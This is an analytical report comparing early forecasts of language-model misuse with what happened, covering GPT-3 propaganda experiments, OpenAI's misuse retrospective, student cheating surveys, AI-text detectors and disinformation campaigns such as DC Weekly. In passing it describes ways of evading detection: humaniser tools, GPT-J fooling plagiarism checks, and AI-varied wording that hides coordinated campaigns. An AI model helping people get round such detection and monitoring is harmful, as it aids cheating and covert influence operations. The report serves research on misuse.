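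A covert campaign that hires outside writers has to pay them, and any of them could expose it. People in Russia had recently paid American freelancers $75 to $200 per article for one disinformation campaign. With GPT-3, a few editors could correct the model's drafts instead. The model could therefore help a campaign that wanted original articles in a foreign language, but it would be much less useful for repeating old slogans.

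The Georgetown team expected models to help people produce more messages, but did not predict that GPT-3 would replace troll farms. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgement that no existing autonomous system could take over all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. They called their results a "low-end estimate" because a hostile state would have more money and fewer scruples. They thought China and Russia could build such a system, but said it was hard to know whether those countries would choose to.

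Lohn also pointed out that a propagandist needed more than text. Running GPT-3 at scale cost too much for individual hackers, though not for powerful states, and a campaign needed many social media accounts to spread its messages. The team recommended that platforms focus on finding fake accounts, since they saw little hope of recognising GPT-3's text. This advice was useful even if nobody ever used GPT-3 for propaganda, because campaigns with human writers also need fake accounts.

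*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a standard set of benchmarks from Stanford, later included two of the six tasks, reiteration and wedging, with people rating the output. Researchers could then compare how well models wrote propaganda, but they still had no comparable measure of whether anyone was using the models to write it.

### Where the 2021 risk surveys put cheating

In late 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They marked each risk as either "observed" or "anticipated", where "anticipated" meant that its likelihood needed further study. They did not rank the risks by likelihood.

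"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" (2022) classed all four malicious uses as anticipated rather than observed: disinformation, fraud and scams, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance or censorship. The observed risks included false information and harmful medical or legal advice. This seems at first to suggest that language models were harming honest users before criminals and propagandists had found a use for them.

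The labels are less consistent than they look. One example of harmful medical advice came from a test in which doctors asked a GPT-3 chatbot about a fictitious patient. If a test counts as observation, researchers had observed disinformation too, and Weidinger and colleagues cited both the student's blog post and the experiment with extremist text. They also wrote that false "majority opinions" had already appeared in a 2017 American public consultation, where automated submissions swamped the real ones. That happened before GPT-2 existed, so it was evidence that people wanted such text, not that anyone had used a modern language model to produce it. The labels are best read as a rough guide to how much Weidinger and colleagues knew about each risk.

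Their account of fraud was more specific. Like Brundage and colleagues in 2018, they expected criminals to gain from sending more personal messages, but they also thought a model could keep up a conversation with the victim. At the time, most scams began with an automated message, and a person took over once someone replied. If a model could handle the first few replies, criminals could find the most gullible people before spending any of their own time.

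Weidinger and colleagues wrote several paragraphs on imitating someone's writing style for scams or political manipulation, but only one sentence on cheating. They noted that people might also present a model's output as their own work, "for example, to cheat on an exam". They finished the report in summer 2021 and left out risks that depended on specific applications or on abilities several years away. ChatGPT, an application that made cheating easy, was released little more than a year later.

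The Stanford survey came closer, discussing cheating in its chapter on education. Its chapter on misuse defined misuse as deliberately causing harm, and covered disinformation and harassment. In the education chapter, Ali Malik and colleagues asked, "Was this work done by the learner or a foundation model?" They expected that teachers would find it harder to tell how much a student had contributed and to detect plagiarism. One example they considered was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on GPT-3, which could solve many beginners' exercises and might stop novices from learning. They suggested studying how schools had adapted to calculators and Google Translate.

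This forecast was better than anything about students in the lists of malicious uses. It covered the people involved, the difficulty for teachers, and a product that was already causing that difficulty. But it appeared in writing about education, so someone who read only the misuse chapter would have missed it. Researchers were also starting to test the problem. *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models* (2022) showed that GPT-J could complete programming assignments in ways that were hard to detect. Because GPT-J is an open-weight model, people could run it on computers that no API provider could monitor.

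### The first misuse of the API

One of the first publicly documented misuses of GPT-3 occurred in AI Dungeon, a game made by the Utah company Latitude in which players typed what they wanted to do and a language model continued the story. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), a new monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude introduced a test filter on 26 April 2021 without telling its players.

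Latitude later admitted, in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, that the first version of the filter had banned some players by mistake. Its staff also had to read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's rules. Players considered this an invasion of privacy, and Latitude stopped the practice in August 2021. Many players got the offending content without asking for it, because Latitude had fine-tuned the model on stories that it had not screened properly, some of which contained unsafe material. A count of forbidden outputs would therefore have overstated how many players were trying to misuse the game.

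Neither OpenAI's 2019 list nor the one in the GPT-3 paper included anything like this. Both focused on people who would use generated text to deceive or harass others, but these players wanted to read it themselves.

### OpenAI's 2022 retrospective

In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reviewed almost two years of running the API. Its first named author, Miles Brundage, had also led the 2018 report on malicious use, so he had an unusual chance to compare the early warnings with what customers did.

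OpenAI had started with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how quickly. It had designed its rules and detection systems mainly for the dangers researchers had warned about, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It had paid particular attention to influence operations (organised, covert attempts to change public opinion) and helped run a workshop on them in October 2021 that led to a 2023 report.

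OpenAI said that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. For example, spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies had featured less prominently in its early assessments. OpenAI had also been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

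The spam should not have been a complete surprise, since OpenAI listed it in 2019 and again in 2020. OpenAI's mistake was in how much emphasis it gave spam. The early lists did miss racist role-play, for much the same reason that they missed the AI Dungeon stories.

OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output because it worried that the model would automate the long misleading articles that people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. It later ran a pilot study that let a small number of customers generate longer texts, and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts that spread misleading content, or increase engagement with it, might be a greater danger.

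The limit may have failed because spam and abusive posts are usually short, and because someone who wants a long article can generate it in pieces. In the Georgetown experiments, GPT-3 had also been better at short messages than at long stories. The pilot was a weak test of the original fear, because the few customers who had agreed to work with OpenAI were unlikely to include a state propagandist whom the limit might have deterred. The pilot did show that the limit was a poor way to reduce ordinary violations, and the limit also made legitimate long documents harder to write.

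OpenAI published no figures beyond "hundreds". It did not say how many customers it had, how many of the people it stopped were spreading disinformation, or how many cases it thought it had missed. The post does not rule out that disinformation was the largest single category. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics later that year.

OpenAI's API customers were also not typical of the people who might want to misuse a model, because for most of this period they had to join a waiting list and describe what they wanted to build. A careful propagandist might have lied, stayed away or used a different model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reassure people that it could catch misuse, especially as it had just opened the API to anyone in a supported country.

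Even so, there is good reason to believe the central finding. OpenAI had designed its systems to look for political content and malware, so they should have caught these more readily than medical spam. The systems still found much other misuse, which is strong evidence that the early warnings were too narrow. The company also had little to gain from inventing an error in its own forecasts. Its account is convincing evidence of which kinds of misuse occurred, but not of how common they were.

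The retrospective does not mention student cheating, but this is weak evidence that students were not using GPT-3. A request for an essay on *Macbeth* looks the same whether it comes from a student who is cheating or a teacher preparing a lesson. OpenAI was building software to recognise hate speech, violence, harassment, self-harm and erotic content, none of which appears in an ordinary school essay.

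## 2022 to 2026: student cheating

Early threat assessments contained only a sentence or two about students, but a few people in education took the subject more seriously. Some expected more cheating, and some expected cheating that teachers could not detect. After ChatGPT came out, others announced the end of the essay. These three predictions have not held up equally well.

### Who foresaw it

*Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)* (Dehouche, 2021) gave an early demonstration of how any student could cheat with AI. Nassim Dehouche, who taught business at a university in Thailand, used GPT-3, through the game AI Dungeon, to write a short academic essay on the networks of allied companies in post-war Japan. About once every ten sentences, GPT-3 wrote something too nonsensical or repetitive to keep, so Dehouche had it try again. A plagiarism checker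 passed the essay as original.

Dehouche warned that GPT-3 could make plagiarism easier and that universities were already late in responding, but did not predict how many students would cheat. Plagiarism normally means presenting other people's work as one's own, but when a program had recombined the writing of many authors, it was no longer obvious whose work was being presented. Social Science Space's *Will Artificial Intelligence Foster Plagiarism?* raised a similar worry in November 2021, when some universities were already reporting more cheating because of the pandemic.

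In a blog post, Mike Sharples of the Open University in Britain warned that the technology could become "a gift for student cheats" (Sharples, 2022). *Automated Essay Writing* (Sharples, 2022) then argued that it was reasonable to expect more students to pay for essays as the price fell. Essay mills, which are companies that write essays to order, charged up to £400 for 20 pages, and 15.7% of students surveyed in an earlier study had admitted to paying someone for an assignment. GPT-3 could write an essay in seconds for about 50 US cents.

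Sharples also thought that trying to detect generated essays would lead to a "futile computational arms race", and told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that detection tools were unlikely to succeed. He made an exception for checking references, since GPT-3 had invented the one in his sample essay. He wrote that an education system dependent on written assessment might have passed its peak, and expected schools to ignore the problem, then resist it, and only belatedly accommodate it. He quoted an earlier warning from Turnitin, the leading plagiarism-checking company, which wrote of an "oncoming AI wave" in May 2020, the same month that the GPT-3 paper listed essay fraud among the model's possible misuses.

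The wider alarm began within days of ChatGPT's release. Plagiarism Today's *Why Teachers Are Worried About AI* (2022) describes an Atlantic article in which Stephen Marche declared that "the college essay is dead". It also mentions students who had already confessed to using AI for their papers, but takes a calmer view, pointing out that essay mills had been undermining the essay for decades.

Marche's claim was wrong if taken literally, because students were still writing essays in 2026. But assessment did change. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), 65% of British undergraduates thought it had changed significantly in response to AI. Sharples's more careful prediction that teachers would have to rely less heavily on written coursework was closer to the truth.

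### How many students use AI

Stephenson and Armstrong's survey is the third in an annual series by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. Each year, HEPI asks about 1,000 undergraduates in which ways they have ever used AI to prepare assessed work.

| Use in assessed work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the uses listed | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| Asking AI to explain concepts | 36% | 58% | 61% |
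| Generating text, then editing it and including it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Including generated text directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Press reports usually put the share of students using AI for assessments in 2025 at 88%. Most of this use is not cheating. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a concept is doing much the same as one who asks a friend, and some universities now require students to use AI in assessments.

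Including generated text directly is closer to what teachers feared in 2022. It quadrupled in two years, but only one student in eight had done it by the 2026 edition. The share of students who considered it acceptable rose from 3% to 15% over the same period. The share who had done it is still an imperfect measure of cheating, because some assignments allow it. A student who rewords an essay written by a chatbot may also be breaking the rules, but would be counted in the row above. The figure also covers anyone who has ever included generated text, so it might count final-year students who did so only in their first year, and it could rise even if the number of students doing it each term stayed the same.

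*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Only 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% said some of it and 23% a little. More teenagers used chatbots for research (48%) and maths problems (43%) than for editing their own writing (35%).

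Progressive Review's *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026) gives earlier Pew figures of 13% for 2023 and 26% for 2024. Those earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so part of the apparent doubling since 2024 comes from counting other chatbots.

McClain and colleagues also asked about cheating by other students, and 59% of teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including 34% who said extremely or very often. These answers show that AI cheating is common knowledge in schools, but not how many students do it, because a whole class can hear one student boast about a generated essay. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) points out that Pew did not ask teenagers whether they had used a chatbot to write an essay themselves.

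### Whether more students cheat

Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University compared cheating before and after ChatGPT using surveys of high school students that Challenge Success, a nonprofit Pope co-founded, had run for more than 15 years. Spector (2023) reports in *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?* that 60% to 70% of students had long admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the previous month, and that this share stayed about the same or fell slightly in 2023. The anonymous surveys asked about particular acts, such as copying material word for word, rather than whether students cheated.

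Lee, Pope and colleagues also surveyed the same three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Challenge Success's summary says cheating stayed relatively stable overall, with some changes depending on the type of cheating. Most students thought having a chatbot write a whole paper should not be allowed.

These surveys came very early. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) cites a Pew survey from autumn 2023 in which nearly a third of teenagers had never heard of ChatGPT and another 44% had heard only a little about it. Lee said that high school students were "underwhelmed" by chatbots. Few students used ChatGPT, so it is not surprising that it had little effect on how many cheated.

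The follow-up, *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (summarised in Challenge Success, 2026), therefore carries more weight. It covered 4,354 students at six high schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Lee, Pope and colleagues again concluded that AI had not changed the pattern of cheating.

Later results point to a small change in how students cheat. Challenge Success' *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026) compares surveys of 13,524 students in early 2024, 22,460 in the following school year and 6,499 in autumn 2025. Most kinds of cheating remained stable. Students worked together less often when told to work alone, and copied each other's homework slightly less. Unauthorised use of AI rose slightly. Challenge Success suggests that chatbots may be replacing the classmates who used to help.

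The 60% to 70% figure counts students who cheated at least once in some way, not how much each one cheated. Someone who copied a friend's homework in 2021 and had a chatbot write three essays in 2025 counts once in each survey. The figure was also high to begin with. In Vox, Lee mentions studies from the 2010s that put it above 80% for high schoolers. Surveys like these are good evidence that ChatGPT did not turn large numbers of honest students into cheats, but much weaker evidence about how much work students who already cheated now give to AI.

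In spring 2024, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues conducted a far larger survey, asking more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public research universities about AI. They published the results in *Science* in May 2026. In an interview with Maya L. Kapoor of the same university, Chirikov said that 26% of daily AI users had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. At least 9% of all AI users had done so, or roughly 6% of all students, since about two thirds used AI.

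Chirikov considered these numbers conservative. Students had to recognise that their use broke a rule, which is hard when one course bans AI and the next allows it even in exams. The data were also two years old when published, and Times Higher Education (2026) warned that such research might not show the whole picture. The figures also do not establish that frequent use leads to cheating, because students who were going to cheat anyway may use AI more.

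Chirikov's team used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly. One common method of this kind gives half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with an admission of cheating added. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of students have cheated, although nobody has confessed individually. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites other surveys designed to reduce embarrassment, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. These surveys do not show whether a student cheated once or every week.

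Embarrassment can lead people to overstate their AI use as well as understate it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas notes that people who feel they ought to use AI more may exaggerate their use.

### Proven cases at British universities

Universities' disciplinary records don't rely on students to report their own cheating, but they have a worse problem because they omit cheating that was never proven. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 155 British universities for their proven cases of misconduct, and 131 supplied at least some data.

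| Academic year | Proven AI cases per 1,000 students | Proven plagiarism cases per 1,000 students | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.6 | 19 | 20.6 |
| 2023–24 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 20.3 |
| 2024–25, projected | 7.5 | 8.5 | 16.0 |

AI cheating cases more than quadrupled, but the combined number of AI and plagiarism cases fell by more than a fifth. One explanation is that students who would once have copied from a website now use a chatbot.

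The starting figures may come from different years. The AI rate of 1.6 is for 2022–23, but NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) dates the plagiarism rate of 19 to 2019–20, before ChatGPT existed. If there were practically no AI cases that year, the combined rate rose from 19 to 20.3 and then fell to 16. The final drop is also too large to be explained by AI cases simply replacing plagiarism cases, since plagiarism fell by 6.7 cases per 1,000 in the last year while AI cases rose by only 2.4.

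Fewer students may have been cheating in these ways, or universities may have been catching a smaller share of them. The Guardian notes that plagiarism had increased when assessments moved online during the pandemic, so a return to exam halls could have reduced it. But cheating may also have become harder to prove, because a generated passage, unlike a copied one, has no source that an investigator can compare with the student's essay. Peter Scarfe, a psychologist at the University of Reading, told the newspaper that AI use was "near impossible to prove".

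A difference in detection alone could produce the Guardian's pattern. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 students copy from published sources, and a university proves 20 of these cases. Then all 40 switch to chatbots, and another 60 students start cheating with them too. If the university can prove only a tenth of these 100 cases, the number of proven cases falls from 20 to 10 while the number of students cheating rises from 40 to 100.

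Record-keeping also distorts the figures. More than 27% of the universities that replied did not yet record AI misuse separately in 2023–24. As more of them create the category, the count will rise even if students' behaviour doesn't change. The figures are useful for studying how universities enforce their rules, but they can't measure how common cheating is. In the HEPI survey, 120 students per 1,000 said they had put generated text directly into their work, sixteen times the projected rate of proven cases. Some of those students had permission, and their answers covered more than one year, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

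### Detecting generated work

Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-generated work to their own university's assessments without warning the markers, who failed to detect 94% of it. If every university caught only 6% of cases, the 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 would imply about 85 actual cases per 1,000. This estimate is very rough, because a student who cheats repeatedly has several chances of getting caught, and noticing a suspicious essay is easier than proving a case.

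Detection software identifies AI-written work better than an unsuspecting marker does, but not reliably enough to settle an accusation. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) describes a study in which 14 detectors missed about 20% of AI-generated texts, about 52% once the texts were edited by hand, and 71% once a program had paraphrased them. The worst tools wrongly flagged up to half of the human writing. Other researchers found that detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers as machine-written.

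Those experiments date from 2023, and Chirikov says newer detectors are better. But students can now use "humanisers", programs that reword generated text so that detectors no longer recognise it. The Guardian found dozens of TikTok videos advertising such tools to students. Sharples was right to predict an arms race, though "futile" may be slightly too strong, since detectors still catch students who don't disguise the generated text.

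Even a good detector can wrongly flag many honest students if teachers run it on every essay. Suppose it flags 1% of honest essays, and an honest student hands in 20 a year. If the errors are independent, the student's chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same students, such as those who write in a second language. These errors are more serious than a website wrongly removing a post, because a wrongful cheating conviction may end a student's career.

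In a 2025 survey cited by DeJager, 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors regularly despite their errors, and another 27% had tried them. The threat of detection may discourage students from using AI even when the software is wrong. Fear of an accusation was still among the main reasons British undergraduates gave Stephenson and Armstrong for avoiding AI. That fear presumably also deters honest students from permitted uses.

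### Evidence that doesn't depend on confessions

Researchers can study how students work instead of relying on surveys or detectors. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen. If students had merely become quicker or lazier, they should have spent less time on both.

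Their model assumes that the gap between the two kinds of problem grows steadily after ChatGPT's release:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × quarters since release (for word problems only).

The topic effect controls for differences in problem difficulty, and the quarter effect controls for platform-wide changes. For college students, β was −0.0284, so after eleven quarters they spent about 27% less time on word problems than they otherwise would have (e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73). The reduction was 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth graders.

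The 27% decline could come from students using AI on a much smaller share of their problems, because the model averages logarithms, which gives a few extremely short times a large effect. If a chatbot cuts a four-minute problem to 20 seconds, using it on about one problem in eight would produce the whole decline.

The strongest evidence that AI was responsible comes from ALEKS's college placement tests. Response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but did not fall in supervised ones. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* notes that the researchers could not see what else was on students' screens, so they never observed anyone using a chatbot. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for a drop limited to unsupervised tests and to problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot.

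Rismanchian and colleagues then measured students' performance on supervised questions chosen at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would previously have been right 80% of the time would now be right 75% of the time. (FutureEd reports a fall from 80% to 60%, but that would mean the odds fell by more than 60%.) This part of the study had only 6,698 observations, and the plausible range for the decline runs from 2% to 44%. This is decent evidence of some harm to learning, but the size of the harm remains very uncertain.

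*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found a much larger effect in China. The study followed 26,811 secondary school students in one county, using homework records and closed-book exams. It compared the change in marks for each student who started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18% and time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Monthly exam scores fell by 20%.

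About 81% of the AI users finished their homework much faster than the fastest non-users and got scores typical of a chatbot. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users also got similar exam results to them. This suggests that the harm came from handing the work over to AI rather than from using AI at all.

The study relies partly on self-report, because students said when they had started using AI, though teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The comparison also assumes that users and non-users would have followed the same path without AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school might start using AI and do worse in exams for the same underlying reason. An experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students reduces this concern, because the researchers decided who got a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues report that unrestricted access to GPT-4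 raised scores in maths practice by 48% and lowered later exam scores by 17%.

In a smaller example of the same pattern, marks in a Brown University class roughly halved when a professor named Serrano moved the exam into a supervised room, according to The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*. This was one class in one term, and students can find supervised exams harder for reasons unrelated to AI.

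None of these studies measures cheating exactly, since a student who pastes a practice problem into a chatbot may not be breaking any rule. But they explain how surveys could find stable cheating rates while teachers insisted that something had changed. The number of students who cheat may have barely changed while the amount of schoolwork done by AI grew enormously. The amount of work matters more for judging what students have learned.

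### Why threat assessments gave cheating little weight

OpenAI's early analysts had begun by studying potential attackers and the forums where they gathered. This was a sensible way to look for spammers and foreign agents, but the analysts could not have found students this way, because students had no hostile aim and no need to discuss their plans on a forum.

Students had a strong incentive to cheat with language models. Chirikov describes undergraduates who need near-perfect grades for internships and graduate school, and who can replace a night's work with something generated in under 30 minutes. Propagandists already have staff who can write, and they gain from a language model only if it beats their existing methods. Students previously had to write an essay themselves, copy one or pay for one.

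Once ChatGPT was available for free, students could use AI to cheat without special skill or access. The number of people who might misuse AI rose from perhaps thousands with malicious plans to many millions of students. GPT-3 could already write a passable essay in 2020, so analysts who worried about the next model's capabilities were tracking the wrong variable for this kind of misuse.

A reasonable defence of the threat assessments is that an analyst who ranks risks by likelihood and harm should put a successful terrorist attack far above a fraudulent essay, and that security researchers did not set out to study schools. This defence works for the 2018 report on malicious use, which excluded cheating by definition. It is less persuasive for OpenAI, which had itself named essay fraud and later released the product that students used. One fraudulent essay does trivial harm, but students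 submit many of them, and if Strömberg and colleagues are even half right about exam scores, the total harm is not small.

Some people who track AI risks have since broadened their definitions of misuse. The OECD's *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the findings from Chirikov's study as misuse that led to harm. A forecaster using that definition in 2020 would have had to consider misuse by students.

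### Restrictions in schools

Restricting AI has fallen mainly to schools because a chatbot's developer can't easily tell a cheating student's request from a teacher's. Some American districts blocked chatbots on school devices and networks in 2023, then lifted the bans because, as Lee told Spector, they did not work.

A ban limited to younger children would cover the ages at which Rismanchian and colleagues found the least change in behaviour. It might still be worthwhile in middle schools, because Strömberg and colleagues found that AI harmed exam results more among younger secondary students than among older ones. But districts cannot control what children do on their phones at home, where they do most of their homework. A ban would at least tell students what the rule is. In DeJager's survey of school staff, which was not nationally representative, only about three in ten said their district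 had a formal AI policy.

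## 2023 to 2026: disinformation

Students quickly took up ChatGPT, but people who had thought hard about whether propagandists would do the same gave opposite answers.

### Rival forecasts

Researchers at Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI made the most detailed forecast. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which drew on the October 2021 workshop, predicted that language models would change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Campaigns would grow, and operators might try new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time. Messages would read better, especially when propagandists did not know their target's language or culture. Investigators would find campaigns harder to discover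 because they could no longer rely on searches for copied text.

Goldstein and colleagues had "high confidence" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how people would use them. They gave no dates. One of their open questions was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, though ChatGPT had been available for more than a month when they published in January 2023.

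Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that such models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". His main reason was cost. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election, he wrote, whereas a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 and would soon be cheaper. He did not think the models' errors would deter propagandists, because Russian propaganda already relied more on volume and confusion than on consistency.

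Marcus thought the wave had already reached Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. But this misuse was not malicious, as the programmers who posted the answers were not trying to deceive anyone about politics. The episode showed that people would post generated text in bulk, but not that propagandists would.

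According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially when a human edited its output.

Early in 2023, Meta announced a model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access. About a week later someone leaked it, which made it the most capable language model that anyone could download. Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagreed in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They pointed out that slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use except in a research study. They said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent "in the next few months".

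### Where a cheap writer helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that producing lies had never been the hard part. A campaign has to write its messages, distribute them through accounts or websites, get real people to read them, and persuade those readers. A language model makes the writing much cheaper, but the campaign can still fail at any of the other steps.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a campaign spends a share s of its budget on writing, and its other costs grow in proportion to its size. If writing becomes free, the same budget pays for a campaign

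1/(1 − s) times as large.

A campaign can grow by only a quarter if writing takes up 20% of its budget, but it can become ten times as large if writing takes up 90%. Marcus's argument depends on writing's share of the budget being high, and Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on it being low.

The best-known example suggests that writing is a fairly small share of the work in a disinformation campaign. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or about two and a half per person. Unless that count leaves out a great deal, the staff must have spent most of their time on something other than writing. The agency ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

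Language models can also help a little with distribution. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which covers Taiwan and India, describes Indian operators who still paid people to post messages, because labour was cheap, but used AI to vary the wording so that neither people nor software would recognise a coordinated campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor had guessed that writing text by hand might be cheaper for anyone trying to evade detection, but they were thinking of software that recognises AI-generated text. For operators who worry more about detection of repeated text, using AI is cheaper than writing each variation by hand.

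Getting people to read messages is harder than producing them. A campaign's posts mostly compete for the same limited attention, so doubling their number may add few readers. Persuasion depends on the form of the message. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the biggest threat from language models was probably personalised conversation rather than easily produced text. Goldstein and colleagues had listed the same tactic, so the two forecasts were more similar than they first appear.

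Some campaigns try to distract people or stir up those who already agree, rather than change minds. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues cite this as a rare example of an operation whose effect is easy to trace, since neither event would have happened without it.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

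DC Weekly was a propaganda website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, and belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Around 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, which let researchers compare its work with and without a language model. The operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a comment that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light.

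Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of the site's articles. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before, and covered a wider range of topics. To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and tested them on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims, by about the same amount, and readers found the site equally credible.

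GPT-3 let the operators take a story from a mainstream source, give it their own slant and publish it in words that a search engine could not match to the original, which is close to what Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. Lower writing costs explain the switch less well, because copying had already cost almost nothing. The study covers only one site, though, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out that another change the operators made at the same time contributed to the increase in output.

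Most of the rewritten articles on DC Weekly were meant to make the site look genuine. Its real purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated one story's claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and so did members of the US Congress. The invented stories probably reached far more people than the thousands of articles around them. Such articles were still useful after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, because the operators could quickly set up similar sites under other names.

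### The 2024 elections

As many as two billion people were expected to vote in 2024, and many commentators feared that AI would mislead them. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral examples of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) during the British general election and 11 during the European Union and French elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*.

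In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute's researchers had found no conclusive evidence that misleading AI content had meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. Such content was rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

Meta reached a similar conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024). It reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during major elections. Meta removed around 20 covert influence operations in 2024. Most of the operations it has disrupted struggled to attract real audiences, and AI gave them only "incremental" gains.

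Meta had an obvious interest in reporting that it had the problem under control. The 1% figure also depends on someone recognising that AI made the content, which is easier with a strange-looking photograph than with a written comment that resembles thousands of others. The figure is decent evidence that deepfakes did not dominate election misinformation, but much weaker evidence about generated text.

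In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in a *WIRED* database. They judged that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a count of misinformation about the 2024 American election in which "cheap fakes", made by simple methods such as slowing down a video, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

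Kapoor and Narayanan were evaluating their own forecast, but their reasoning is easy to check. The most famous case was a recorded phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. This argument is weaker for campaigns that need many different messages, because 10,000 of them at $300 each would cost $3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might be missing many entries.

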